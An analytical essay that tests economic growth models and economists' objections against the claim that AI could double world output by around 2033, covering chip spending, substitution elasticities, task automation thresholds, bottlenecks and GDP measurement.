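Erdil used revenue to estimate when AI might take over remote work, meaning all work that people can do from home on a computer. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of GDP and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, so he put the pay for remote work there at $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion for the world. He reduced this to $20 trillion because a smaller share of work in other countries can be done remotely.

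He then asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion if it kept growing exponentially. He chose Nvidia because it publishes its accounts every quarter and sells to labs, cloud companies and other users of AI. In April 2025, the answer was seven to eight years, or 2032–2033.

Erdil did not expect this to happen. Nvidia's yearly revenue had been rising by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach his target. He thought that projection was too pessimistic but saw it as a reason to expect slower growth. He also pointed to internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, reaching $800 billion in 2000, and then grew about ten times more slowly. His median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years, and he gave a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

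Nvidia has since grown much faster than the straight line, which adds $20 billion to yearly revenue every quarter and would have reached only about $260 billion in 2026. Lee and Greenbaum's assumptions imply that Nvidia will sell about $340 billion of data-centre equipment that year, up from roughly $100 billion in 2024 by Erdil's estimate. That is growth of about 85% a year. If that continued, Nvidia's sales would reach $20 trillion in 2033. At 70% a year, they would reach it in 2034.

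The labs' revenue is a better measure of what customers pay for AI work. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate of $131 billion would reach $20 trillion in mid-2031 if it tripled every year, or early in 2034 if it doubled. The updated extrapolation still gives dates in the early 2030s. But the target will be higher by then because wages rise too. Past booms also show that it is risky to assume constant growth for so long.

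Even if AI revenue reached $20 trillion, world GDP would not necessarily rise by that amount. Suppose a firm pays a bookkeeper $50,000 a year and replaces her with AI at the same price. AI revenue rises by $50,000, but the firm produces no more than before. World output increases only if the bookkeeper finds other useful work. If the AI costs $5,000 instead, AI revenue rises by only $5,000, but the economy gains as much from her new job, and the firm has $45,000 left to spend on something else.

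Revenue can therefore be higher or lower than the output AI adds. A technology can also be worth much more to its users than they pay for it, as American railroads were.

Suppose AI did all the world's remote work and everyone who had done it found other work at the same pay. Those workers earn $20 trillion of the roughly $77 trillion that workers receive in this production function, so the change would be like adding 26% to the world's labour and would raise output by 15%.

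### How easily one kind of work replaces another

To double output, AI would have to do far more remote work than people do now. The value of the extra work depends on the elasticity of substitution between remote and physical work, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If remote work becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical work, and companies respond by using 2% more of it relative to physical work, the elasticity is 2. The elasticity is very high between two brands of the same nail and close to zero between left and right shoes. In the production function above, the elasticity between capital and labour is exactly 1.

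An extended version of the formula allows other values. Let *R* be the amount of remote work and *P* the amount of physical work, each measured relative to today, and let *σ* be the elasticity between them. Total labour, also relative to today, is then

*L* = (0.26 × *R*^*ρ* + 0.74 × *P*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

The weights are the two kinds of work's shares of wages. (When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes *R*^0.26 × *P*^0.74.) If AI multiplies remote work while capital and physical work stay the same, output rises as follows:

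| Amount of remote work | Perfect substitutes | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | +106% | +43% | +17% |
| 100 times today's | +618% | +105% | +20% |

The earlier agent counts were based on perfect substitution, meaning that each new agent was as useful as another worker of any kind. If the elasticity of substitution between remote and physical work is 0.5, even an unlimited amount of remote work would raise output by only about 20%, because remote workers depend on physical ones, as architects depend on builders. If robots could do physical work as well, both kinds of labour would grow and this limit would disappear.

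If AI can do remote work, falling prices could make a hundredfold increase in that work affordable within a few years. This would be enough to double output at an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, going from ten times as much remote work to a hundred times would add only about two percentage points.

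## What do growth models that predict a doubling assume?

The production function shows how much a given amount of AI work would produce, but not what people would do with that output. If they spend part of it on more computing power, AI can do more work, which raises output and leaves more to invest. Growth models that predict a doubling of world output within a few years depend on this feedback loop.

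### Why growth would speed up

Economists call an input accumulable if people can get more of it by investing. Machines are accumulable, but workers are not, because a company that wants more of them has to hire them away from someone else. Adding machines without adding workers therefore brings smaller and smaller gains, and growth fades unless technology improves.

Most of this literature starts from Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy). In the past, better technology allowed the population to grow, and more people had more ideas, so growth accelerated. That loop broke around 1900, when population growth stopped keeping up with output. Davidson argued that AI could restore it. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) describes the restored loop as one in which more ideas lead to more AI systems, which produce more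 ideas.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed the arguments for and against this idea. Their first model has two equations:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*β*

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(−*φ*) × *I*^*λ*

Here *K* is everything that investment can buy, including AI workers, and *I* is spending on research. The factor *A*^(−*φ*) makes each improvement in technology harder than the last. Growth accelerates if *λ*/*φ* + *β* is greater than 1. Erdil and Besiroglu take *λ*/*φ* to be about 0.32, based on American data. At that value, doubling research spending eventually raises *A* by about 25%.

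Suppose a country doubles all the inputs that money can buy, both in production and in research. Today those inputs are capital, with an exponent of 0.4, so output rises by a factor of 2^0.4 × 2^(0.4 × 0.32) = 1.44. The country has twice as many machines but only 44% more output to spend on the next round of investment. If AI could do all work, the exponent would be 1 and output would rise by a factor of 2 × 1.25 = 2.5, so each round of investment would pay for a larger one.

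With that exponent, each doubling of output would take about 20% less time than the one before. But a forecast for 2033 depends on how long the first doubling takes, which the condition for acceleration doesn't determine.

Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the theory fits the long history of growth, but concede that institutions, such as secure property rights, may also explain that history. If so, adding AI workers alone would speed up growth less.

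### How cheap an AI worker has to be

Their second model removes technological progress altogether and still produces very fast growth. Output depends on labour and capital, with exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, and investment can increase both:

yearly change in *L* = *s* × *f* × *Y* / *c* − *δ* × *L*

yearly change in *K* = *s* × (1 − *f*) × *Y* − *δ* × *K*

The economy invests a share *s* of its output and spends a fraction *f* of that on AI workers, each of which costs *c* to build. The last term in each line is what wears out. Erdil and Besiroglu find that long-run growth exceeds 30% a year if

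*c* ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

They estimate *c* at $15,000, the price of enough chips to match a human brain. At that price, the economy has to invest 20% of its output, less than the world invests now. At $30,000, roughly the price of one H100, it would have to invest 32%.

That result assumes that little capital wears out each year. If chips lose 30% of their capacity a year, a common estimate, and other capital loses 5%, the combination of $15,000 and 20% gives long-run growth of about 10% instead of 30%. On the other hand, the formula leaves out improvements in chips and the longer hours AI can work.

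A single doubling could come before the economy settles at any long-run rate. To double world output with extra labour alone, AI would have to do the work of about 1.4 billion people as productive as the average American. At $15,000–30,000 per person, the chips needed would cost $21–43 trillion. On the 70% path, total AI spending since the start of 2026 would pass the lower figure in 2031 and the higher one in 2032. Buildings, power and replacements for worn-out chips would add to the cost, while better chips would reduce it. The spending trend could therefore be enough if AI could replace any worker at those prices. The argument depends mostly on that condition, which covers jobs such as nursing and plumbing.

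Erdil and Besiroglu count growth as explosive only if world output, adjusted for inflation, is more than 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a disaster doesn't qualify. They give widespread automation followed by such growth about even odds by the end of this century. They also report that Davidson gave explosive growth a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* instead reports his figure as a chance of more than 30% that human-level AI arrives in time. In either case, the forecasts in the two works that established the argument for explosive growth extend to 2100.

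### GATE: from money to automated tasks

In 2025, Epoch AI released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model meant to explain how spending produces AI that can replace people. Neither of Erdil and Besiroglu's models explains this. "Endogenous" means that GATE calculates investment and technical progress rather than taking them as inputs.

The first part of the model turns money into effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, gives the yearly change in the stock of effective compute *C* as

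*C* × (growth rate of *S*) − 0.3 × *C* + *I* × *H* × *S*

*S* is the efficiency of the software, *H* is the computing power that a dollar buys, and *I* is investment in new chips. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware helps only new purchases. The middle term is the 30% of the stock that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Fast expansion costs extra because chip factories and their suppliers can't grow quickly. In the model, this extra cost rises more than quadratically with the rate of investment.

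The second part turns effective compute into automated tasks. Training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute used to run models determines how many "digital workers" do them. Below a certain level of training compute, adding more automates no further tasks. Above it, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks until AI can do them all. Developers can also run a model for longer on hard tasks, but this replaces only a limited amount of training compute.

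This part of the model depends on two numbers that nobody knows: the compute needed to automate every task, and how far below that level automation begins. Suppose automation begins at 10% of tasks and full automation takes five more tenfold increases in compute. Each tenfold increase would then automate another 18% of tasks. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and the studies that *GATE* cites imply that better algorithms multiply this by 1.7 to 2.5. Effective training compute has therefore grown roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, full automation would come about five years after automation begins, or ten years if it took ten tenfold increases. If automation required a thousand times more effective compute than today's models use, it would not begin for about three years.

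### GATE: from automated tasks to output

The third part of GATE calculates output. People can't easily replace one task with more of another, so the model gives tasks an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. People whose tasks AI takes over move to the tasks that remain. If AI workers are unlimited in number and can do a share *a* of all tasks, total labour rises by a factor of (1 − *a*)^(−2.54). Combining this with the production function used earlier gives the most that output could rise:

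| Tasks AI can do | Other capital unchanged | Other capital grows as fast as output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +17% | +31% |
| 20% | +41% | +76% |
| 30% | +72% | +147% |
| 40% | +118% | +266% |

Output could therefore double once AI does between 24% and 37% of all tasks. This is much more favourable than the earlier calculation for remote work, which assumed an elasticity of 0.5 and no movement between kinds of job, and limited the gain to about 20%. With the same elasticity, the gain could exceed 40% if everyone who had done remote work moved to physical work. Whether workers can make that move therefore affects the result about as much as the technology does.

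In the last step, an imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption and investment in chips, research and other capital, aiming to maximise consumption over the long run.

### GATE's results and its investment problem

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the GATE model can pass 20% a year when AI can do about 30% of tasks. For growth to pass 30% a year, AI must be able to do 50–70% of tasks. With Epoch AI's default settings, the model predicts that world output will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely.

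The more cautious version of the model assumes that AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, that investors see a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks, and that displaced workers never change jobs. In this version, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive only around full automation.

The default version also has AI investment reaching $25 trillion in 2025, or 24% of world output. That is almost as much as the world invests in everything, and 60 times what the hyperscalers spent that year. The figure is still about 15% of world output when the obstacles to research and investment are included. Potlogea and Ho explain that the planner spends so much because AI could take over work for which people now earn around $50 trillion a year.

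The GATE paper takes this partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but acknowledges that investors may see something the model misses. The second explanation deserves more weight than the paper gives it. A planner who knows how much compute full automation takes can safely spend a quarter of world output to get there, whereas a company that spends too much too early goes bankrupt. GATE's growth rates also depend on that spending. If AI could do 30% of tasks but companies had bought only a sixtieth of the chips GATE assumes, there would be far fewer digital workers and growth would be slower. On the 70% path, spending doesn't reach $25 trillion a year until 2033.

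GATE also leaves out the time companies need to adopt AI, the robots needed for manual work, shortages of training data and the market power of AI companies. It treats the set of tasks as fixed, although past automation has created new ones. Other omissions make its growth predictions too low, since it has no productivity growth outside AI and doesn't allow AI to improve its own software rapidly without more chips. Potlogea and Ho conclude that confident predictions in either direction are hard to defend. Their conclusion is reasonable for the century as a whole, but their results give little support to any particular date.

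### Is automating 13% of tasks enough?

A newer model puts the threshold for explosive growth much lower. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine two feedback loops. In one, higher output pays for more research and more chips. In the other, AI improves the software and chips that it runs on. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, also by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that growth becomes explosive once AI automates 13% of tasks in every sector.

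The threshold would be about 60% with only one kind of research, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's first model. Modeling chip research separately lowers the threshold so much mainly because chip research has historically had much weaker diminishing returns than other research. Better chips also turn the same spending into more AI workers, some of which then design chips. Automating a task in chip research therefore contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating a task in ordinary production.

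Davidson and colleagues warn that the 13% depends on an elasticity of 1 between tasks, which means that enough AI work in a few tasks can always make up for slow progress in the rest. With GATE's elasticity of 0.6, even unlimited AI work in 13% of tasks would raise output by at most 42% unless technology also improved. Davidson and colleagues believe such bottlenecks are important, but show that growth can still become explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough, which is a much stronger condition than reaching 13% once.

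Crossing the threshold also need not bring rapid growth soon, because output just above it could take many decades to grow towards infinity. At 8%, just below the threshold, the long-run growth rate would double. World output would then grow by about 6% a year and take 12 years to double.

Davidson and colleagues give a timeline for one case, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Their simulation reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years. Output can't become infinite, so the result only shows that growth would become extremely fast before something outside the model stopped it. This simulation also leaves out bottlenecks.

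These calculations use returns to research estimated from decades of fairly steady growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring those returns under other conditions as future work. A hundredfold increase in AI chip designers within a few years would be well outside past experience.

### How fast could machines copy themselves?

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving, avoids these estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by assuming no new technology. He starts from the American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, needs certain amounts of electricity, ore and machinery for each tonne it makes. Binder then replaces human workers with robots and chips that the economy also has to build.

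He then applies a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest growth at which every industry still gets the inputs it needs. In simplified form, the method looks for the largest growth rate *g* for which

output ≥ materials used up + worn-out equipment + *g* × equipment in place

holds in every industry at once. Binder finds that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If half of output went to consumers, it would double every 20 months.

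A rough check gives slower but still very fast growth. The world's capital is worth about three years of output. If people reinvested everything they produced, capital would grow by a third each year, less 5% for wear, and would double in a little under three years. The economy Binder models probably grows faster because it makes machinery and raw materials instead of houses and other long-lived goods that don't produce more machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* also allows production methods to change, and its central estimate of the doubling time falls to four to eight months.

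*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* explains that the first doubling would take longer because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to switch at once. Binder expects that once AI can do all human work, overall production would take several years to double and electricity generation about four. In the meantime, investors would bid up machine prices and construction workers' wages, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheaper.

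Raw materials may slow growth more than Binder allows. He notes that mining is only about 1% of output, so even much higher costs would have little effect. But one reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the economy produces. Manufacturers would use less of both metals at such prices, though electronics depend on gold.

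Binder doesn't convert physical output into GDP, which is the larger problem for a GDP forecast. Real GDP growth weights each product by its share of spending. If factories make twice as many goods and the prices of those goods collapse, people may spend most of their income on things whose supply machines didn't increase, such as land or human care. Real GDP would then grow by much less than factory output.

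His calculation also starts only once AI can do people's cognitive work and control robots. He writes that current systems are not close to this and that his own attempts to automate his job have failed.

### What would have to be true by about 2028

The table shows what each model would need for world output to double by 2033. The GATE deadlines assume ordinary growth of 3% until AI can do the required share of tasks, and then steady growth at the rate Potlogea and Ho report for that share. Growth would actually rise as automation spread, so these deadlines could be somewhat later.

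| Model | What AI has to be able to do | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Almost any job, including manual ones, by about 2028 | Chips for one AI worker cost $15,000–30,000, and spending stays near the 70% path |
| GATE, default | 30% of all tasks by the end of 2029 | Investment rises far above the 70% path, and displaced workers change jobs easily |
| GATE, with obstacles | 40% of all tasks by the end of 2027 | Investment is still many times today's |
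| Davidson and colleagues | All software research and 5% of other work by the start of 2028 | Human tasks don't hold back the rest, and chip research stays as productive as in the past |
| Binder | All remote work, and control of robots, by about the start of 2029 | Owners reinvest much of their output, and GDP rises with physical production |

The agreement between these models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they come from a small group of researchers who build on one another's work. GATE takes the gap it assumes between the start and end of automation from a later model by Davidson. Open Philanthropy helped fund Erdil and Besiroglu's review, and Open Philanthropy's successor employs Binder. The models also all assume that AI can take over much of human work, so their results can't confirm that it will.

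Only GATE uses the amount that companies spend to calculate when AI would gain these abilities, and nobody has measured where the curve it relies on starts or ends. The other models take the abilities as given, so someone could accept all their equations and the spending trend and still have no reason to expect the doubling by 2033 rather than 2050.

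## What could hold growth down while computing power keeps growing?

Even if AI could take over much of human work, many economists doubt that the rest of the economy would keep up. Shortages of chips and electricity would slow the growth of computing power, but most of the economists' objections would apply even if both were plentiful.

### Weak links

Suppose an economy produces only opinion articles and buildings, an example from The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. AI can write the articles but can't lay bricks. If people spend equal amounts on the two and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, total output is

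*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*A* + 0.5/*B*)

where *A* is the number of articles and *B* the number of buildings, both relative to today. Ten times as many articles raise output by 82%, and a hundred times as many raise it by 98%. An unlimited number raises it by exactly 100%. Output doubles once, and from then on it can grow only if people put up more buildings.

Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula. If tasks that make up a share *s* of all costs become free and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

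(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

where *σ* is the elasticity between tasks. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3. At that value, if cognitive work worth a third of GDP became free, output would rise by less than a fifth.

The formula leaves out what the displaced workers do next. If all the writers in the example became builders, the number of buildings would double and output would rise fourfold instead of twofold. Erdil and Besiroglu use a formula that accounts for this move. The table shows what share of all tasks, measured by cost, would have to become free for output to double.

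| Elasticity between tasks | Workers and machines stay where they are | They move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 21% | 16% |

Retraining writers as builders takes years, so the right-hand column describes the long run, and 2033 would fall somewhere between the two.

Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity, but it comes from research on how easily machines replace workers. Jones and Tonetti point out that this differs from how easily one task replaces another. When wages rise, firms also hand more tasks to machines, which makes machines look like better substitutes for workers than tasks are for each other. The lower elasticities in the table therefore deserve more weight.

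History also supports the weak-link view. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Growth did not speed up as computers improved, although an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of an essay by Charles Jones.

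Jones and Tonetti argue that faster machines add little to economic growth if they keep doing the same tasks. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. If that is right, the growth of computing power is a poor guide to economic growth, which depends more on how quickly machines take over new tasks.

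The evidence for this estimate is weak, however. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call "heroic". They also find that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If the true automation rate was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

In their slow forecast, AI continues the historical pattern and growth in income per person reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In their fast forecast, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If growth rises steadily between those dates, output would be 50–60% above its 2026 level in 2033 and would double around 2036 or 2037, missing the early 2030s by a few years.

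In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links that hold it back. For example, he writes that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Bayesian Investor's reply, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040. It predicts at least 30% instead, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones considers.

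### When a person has to check the work

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, is more concerned with quality. In Silicon Continent's *Can AI solve Europe’s problems?*, he draws on the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The theory describes processes in which one bad part can ruin everything and more of the other parts can't make up for it, just as two mediocre surgeons can't replace one excellent surgeon.

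For example, if a job has ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 60% of the time. If AI then does nine of the steps perfectly but gets the tenth right only half the time, the job's success rate falls to 50%.

A person can catch such errors, but their time then limits output. Say a lawyer spends eight hours drafting a contract and two hours checking it. If AI drafts it instantly, she can finish five times as many contracts. But if she needs four hours to check a text she didn't write, she can finish only two and a half times as many, however fast the AI becomes.

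Garicano told Epoch AI's podcast that this changes once AI no longer needs supervision. Output in a profession could then jump after years of little apparent change. When asked, he said he thought the economy could have five or ten years of much faster growth. His objection is therefore mainly about when growth speeds up, which depends on how soon people can stop checking AI's work.

### Acemoglu's four numbers

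Acemoglu (2024) holds that neither economic theory nor the data support the more exuberant forecasts for AI. His own estimate, less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, comes from his paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. It multiplies four numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those that are profitable to automate × labour cost saved × labour's share of costs

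The table gives his values, rounded, next to a set of much more generous assumptions.

| Factor | Acemoglu | Generous assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 50% |
| Exposed tasks profitable to automate within ten years | 23% | 80% |
| Labour cost saved on those tasks | 27% | 70% |
| Labour's share of costs | 55% | 55% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.7% | 15% |

Newer systems change the first three numbers. The estimate of exposed tasks was based on early language models, before agents could use other software and work through long jobs. The profitable share comes from a study of image-recognition systems, which companies often had to pay to adapt to each use. A general model spreads that cost over millions of customers, and the price of a given ability has since fallen about 13-fold a year. The labour saving comes from experiments in which people worked with an AI assistant,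 and an AI that finishes the job alone would save more.

Even under the generous assumptions, AI adds only about 1.4% a year. To double output with the same resources, AI would have to save half of all costs. Labour makes up 55% of costs, so if all the savings came from labour, AI would have to save about 90% of what the economy spends on it.

But the method is designed for small changes. When a task becomes very cheap, firms do more of it, and people invest some of the extra income. Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out new products and faster science, and it treats AI as an invention that raises growth only while it spreads. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts inventions of this kind, such as the light bulb, with others whose effects last longer.

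Acemoglu's result depends heavily on his inputs. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of them and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti. Acemoglu's figure is a reasonable estimate of what the systems of 2023 could do, but it can't refute a forecast that assumes much better systems.

### How long new technology takes to spread

The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the United States until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. Electric light and the personal computer each took about 30 years to reach half of households. Steam engines added just 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth for 20 years, and 0.38 points for the next 20.

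A new technology may not raise output much until businesses reorganize work around it. Factory owners gained little by replacing one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. The gains from computers were also slow to arrive. According to Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), American output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, decades after the first microprocessor, before growth slowed.

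AI can spread faster than earlier technologies because it runs on computers and phones that people already own, and a company can give all its customers a new model overnight. In Asterisk, Besiroglu argued that older automation required many costly changes at once, whereas an AI with all of a person's abilities could fit into existing processes. AI labs' revenue has grown rapidly, which supports this up to a point, but a firm can pay for AI long before it reorganises its work.

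Some organisations will be very slow to adopt AI. The blog post *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* gives university faculty senates as an example. Even if AI spread three times as fast as electric light did, it would take ten years to reach half of its eventual users.

Inference Magazine expects AI to add 3–9 percentage points to annual economic growth, probably near the bottom of that range. On top of ordinary growth of 3%, the low end would double output in 12 years and the high end in just over six. However, the magazine made this estimate when AI agents still struggled to make office workers more productive.

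### Robots, buildings and land

More machines don't always mean more output. Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, his co-author on other work about AI and growth) uses self-driving cars as an example in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*. A self-driving car frees the driver to do something else, but the passenger arrives no sooner, and putting more of these cars on the road could even slow everyone down. Shorter trips would require a faster way to travel, which someone would have to invent and build.

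Physical work also needs robots, which cost more than the chips that control them. Industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost about $100,000 each in 2015, according to Erdil and Besiroglu. If half of the 1.4 billion American-level workers needed for a doubling had to be robots at that price, the robots would cost $70 trillion. That is more than the $46 trillion of total AI spending from 2026 to 2032 on the 70% path.

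Robots that worked around the clock could reduce the cost to about $17 trillion, and mass production would lower it further. Robots' limited skills are a harder problem than their cost. A welding robot, for example, can't fix a leaking pipe in an old house. Until robots can do such jobs, more computing power will do little to raise output in construction, nursing or repairs.

AI can't create more land either, as Conversable Economist notes, but the fixed supply of land would do little to prevent a single doubling of output. If land receives 5% of all income and has an exponent of 0.05 in the production function, doubling every other input would still raise output by 93%. Fixed land matters more after many doublings, or in a city where people need housing close to work.

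Physical experiments also limit how fast research can go. Benjamin Jones writes that if an AI system needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, everyone would have to wait quite a while for the result. A drug trial that follows patients for three years would still take three years even if a computer designed the drug in a day.

### Laws, public resistance and deliberate pauses

Some bottlenecks exist because people want them. European rules require human pilots on the flight deck even though the autopilot can handle most of a flight, and the European Aviation Safety Agency has halted progress towards single-pilot flights. In Germany, works councils, which represent a company's employees, must approve guidelines for recruiting with AI. Silicon Continent reports that some AI projects have stalled for months while companies and works councils negotiated. Garicano also expects doctors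 and lawyers to lobby for laws that protect their work.

*Heretical Thoughts on AI*, by Eli Dourado, concludes that law and social habits, more than technology, hold back some of the largest parts of the economy. Dourado recalls watching a surfing clip at about one frame per second as a teenager and deciding that online video would never work. He was wrong about the technology, but he writes that he would have been right to say that online video would never contribute meaningfully to economic growth.

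Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial technology from spreading abroad. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Governments could control very large training runs for some time, but better algorithms and cheaper chips would let more and more developers train capable models on smaller systems.

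This argument is stronger for the rest of the century than for 2033. The English bans lasted for decades, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation may delay AI's economic impact. They also say that large, visible failures of AI systems could frighten people into action. A rule that lasted only five years could delay a doubling past 2033.

AI companies can also slow down by choice. In 2026, some labs paused part of their training, and there were calls for the whole industry to slow down. A pause in training delays new abilities, but companies can keep building data centres and customers can keep using existing models. Spending on computing power could therefore stay on trend while the abilities expected to double GDP arrive late. The delay would change a forecast for 2033 if the pause lasted several years, but hardly at all if it lasted a few weeks.

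### Benefits that GDP leaves out

AI could also do a great deal of work without raising GDP much. Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, gives two reasons (Turner 2025). The first is zero-sum competition, in which one side gains only what the other loses. If a law firm uses AI to search every possible precedent, the opposing firm does the same, and neither gains a lasting advantage. The same happens when rival companies use AI to improve their advertising. They use more computing power, but their customers may get nothing extra.

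His other reason is that many of AI's benefits will be almost free. Turner imagines a drug that gives everyone a hundred years of perfect health. Once the patent expires and automated factories make the drug for almost nothing, it adds almost nothing to GDP. He cites the economist Martin Feldstein, who argued in 2017 that growth figures had missed much of the improvement in health care, internet services and entertainment. Smartphones had become thousands of times more powerful than the largest computers of the 1960s, but the telecoms industry's share of GDP had hardly changed.

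However, an industry's growth can still raise real GDP even as the industry's share of GDP shrinks. Suppose households spend 5% of their income on legal services. Over several years, the price falls by 90% and people buy five times as much. Spending on legal services halves, yet real GDP rises by about 6%, because statisticians remove the effect of the lower price and count the extra services. If the price fell to zero, they would stop counting further growth in those services.

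Turner's objection is therefore strongest for services that are free from the start and for improvements in quality that statisticians can't measure. Even if the objection is right, AI could make people much better off. But if the gains were mainly free medical advice and better entertainment, world GDP could fall far short of doubling.

### Has growth ever jumped this much?

Davidson argued in a 2021 report that world growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3% a year, so another tenfold rise to 30% has some precedent. In a review of the report, Benjamin Jones replied that this ratio depends on very uncertain figures for ancient growth. If growth was 0.03% instead of 0.3%, it rose a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% a year plausible. With either figure, the record shows a rise of about three percentage points.

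He also calculated that growth of 30% a year would make people about 1,000 times richer after 25 years (more precisely, about 700 times). Americans today have about 100 times the income a person needs to survive. Growth of 30% would therefore have to produce ten times all the progress in human history within 25 years. Airline owners and pilots would lose their livelihoods in the process and would try to stop it.

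Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed growth of 3% in the same way. He added that much of the increase needs no new inventions. Some people already consume more than $1 million a year, and giving everyone that standard of living would raise average income about a hundredfold.

Davidson's second point is more convincing for a single doubling than for a thousandfold increase. Doubling the world's present output would bring it to about $30,000 a person, roughly a third of the American level, and people could live at that level without any new inventions. This also weakens the Foundation for American Innovation's argument that consumption has limits because even a rich car collector has only 24 hours a day to drive, since few people in the world are close to that limit.

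Jones's point about precedent still counts against a doubling by 2033. Growth would have to rise within a few years from about 3% to at least 10.4% a year. That increase of more than seven percentage points is over twice the rise he thinks has a precedent.

### Delay or a lasting limit?

In a debate published by Asterisk, Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy disagreed about whether bottlenecks only postpone fast growth. They estimated the chance that, if AI could do most or all human tasks, growth would reach at least ten times the rate of the past century and stay there for a decade. Besiroglu put it at 65% and Clancy at 10–20%.

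Clancy described invention as an assembly line on which every task has to be finished. If machines do half the tasks instantly, the other half still take as long as before. But if the displaced researchers retrain, twice as many people can work on the remaining tasks, which then take half as long.

Suppose machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, while each remaining task takes 1% more work because new ideas are harder to find. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at about 2%. Growth would become explosive only if automation went much faster or covered every task.

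Besiroglu replied that as other work becomes cheaper, the tasks that only people can do become more valuable, so investors pay more to automate them. Once machines take over these bottleneck tasks, the economy gets the benefit of all the earlier improvements at once. He also thought output could rise tenfold or more even if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a 16-fold increase for that case at an elasticity of 0.5.

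Clancy answered that firms had good reasons to automate bottlenecks throughout the 20th century. Wages rose and research budgets grew, yet growth did not speed up. Besiroglu's best response is that engineers previously had to find a separate way to automate each task, whereas more computing power can improve an AI model at many tasks at once. They therefore disagree about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks, which growth theory can't settle.

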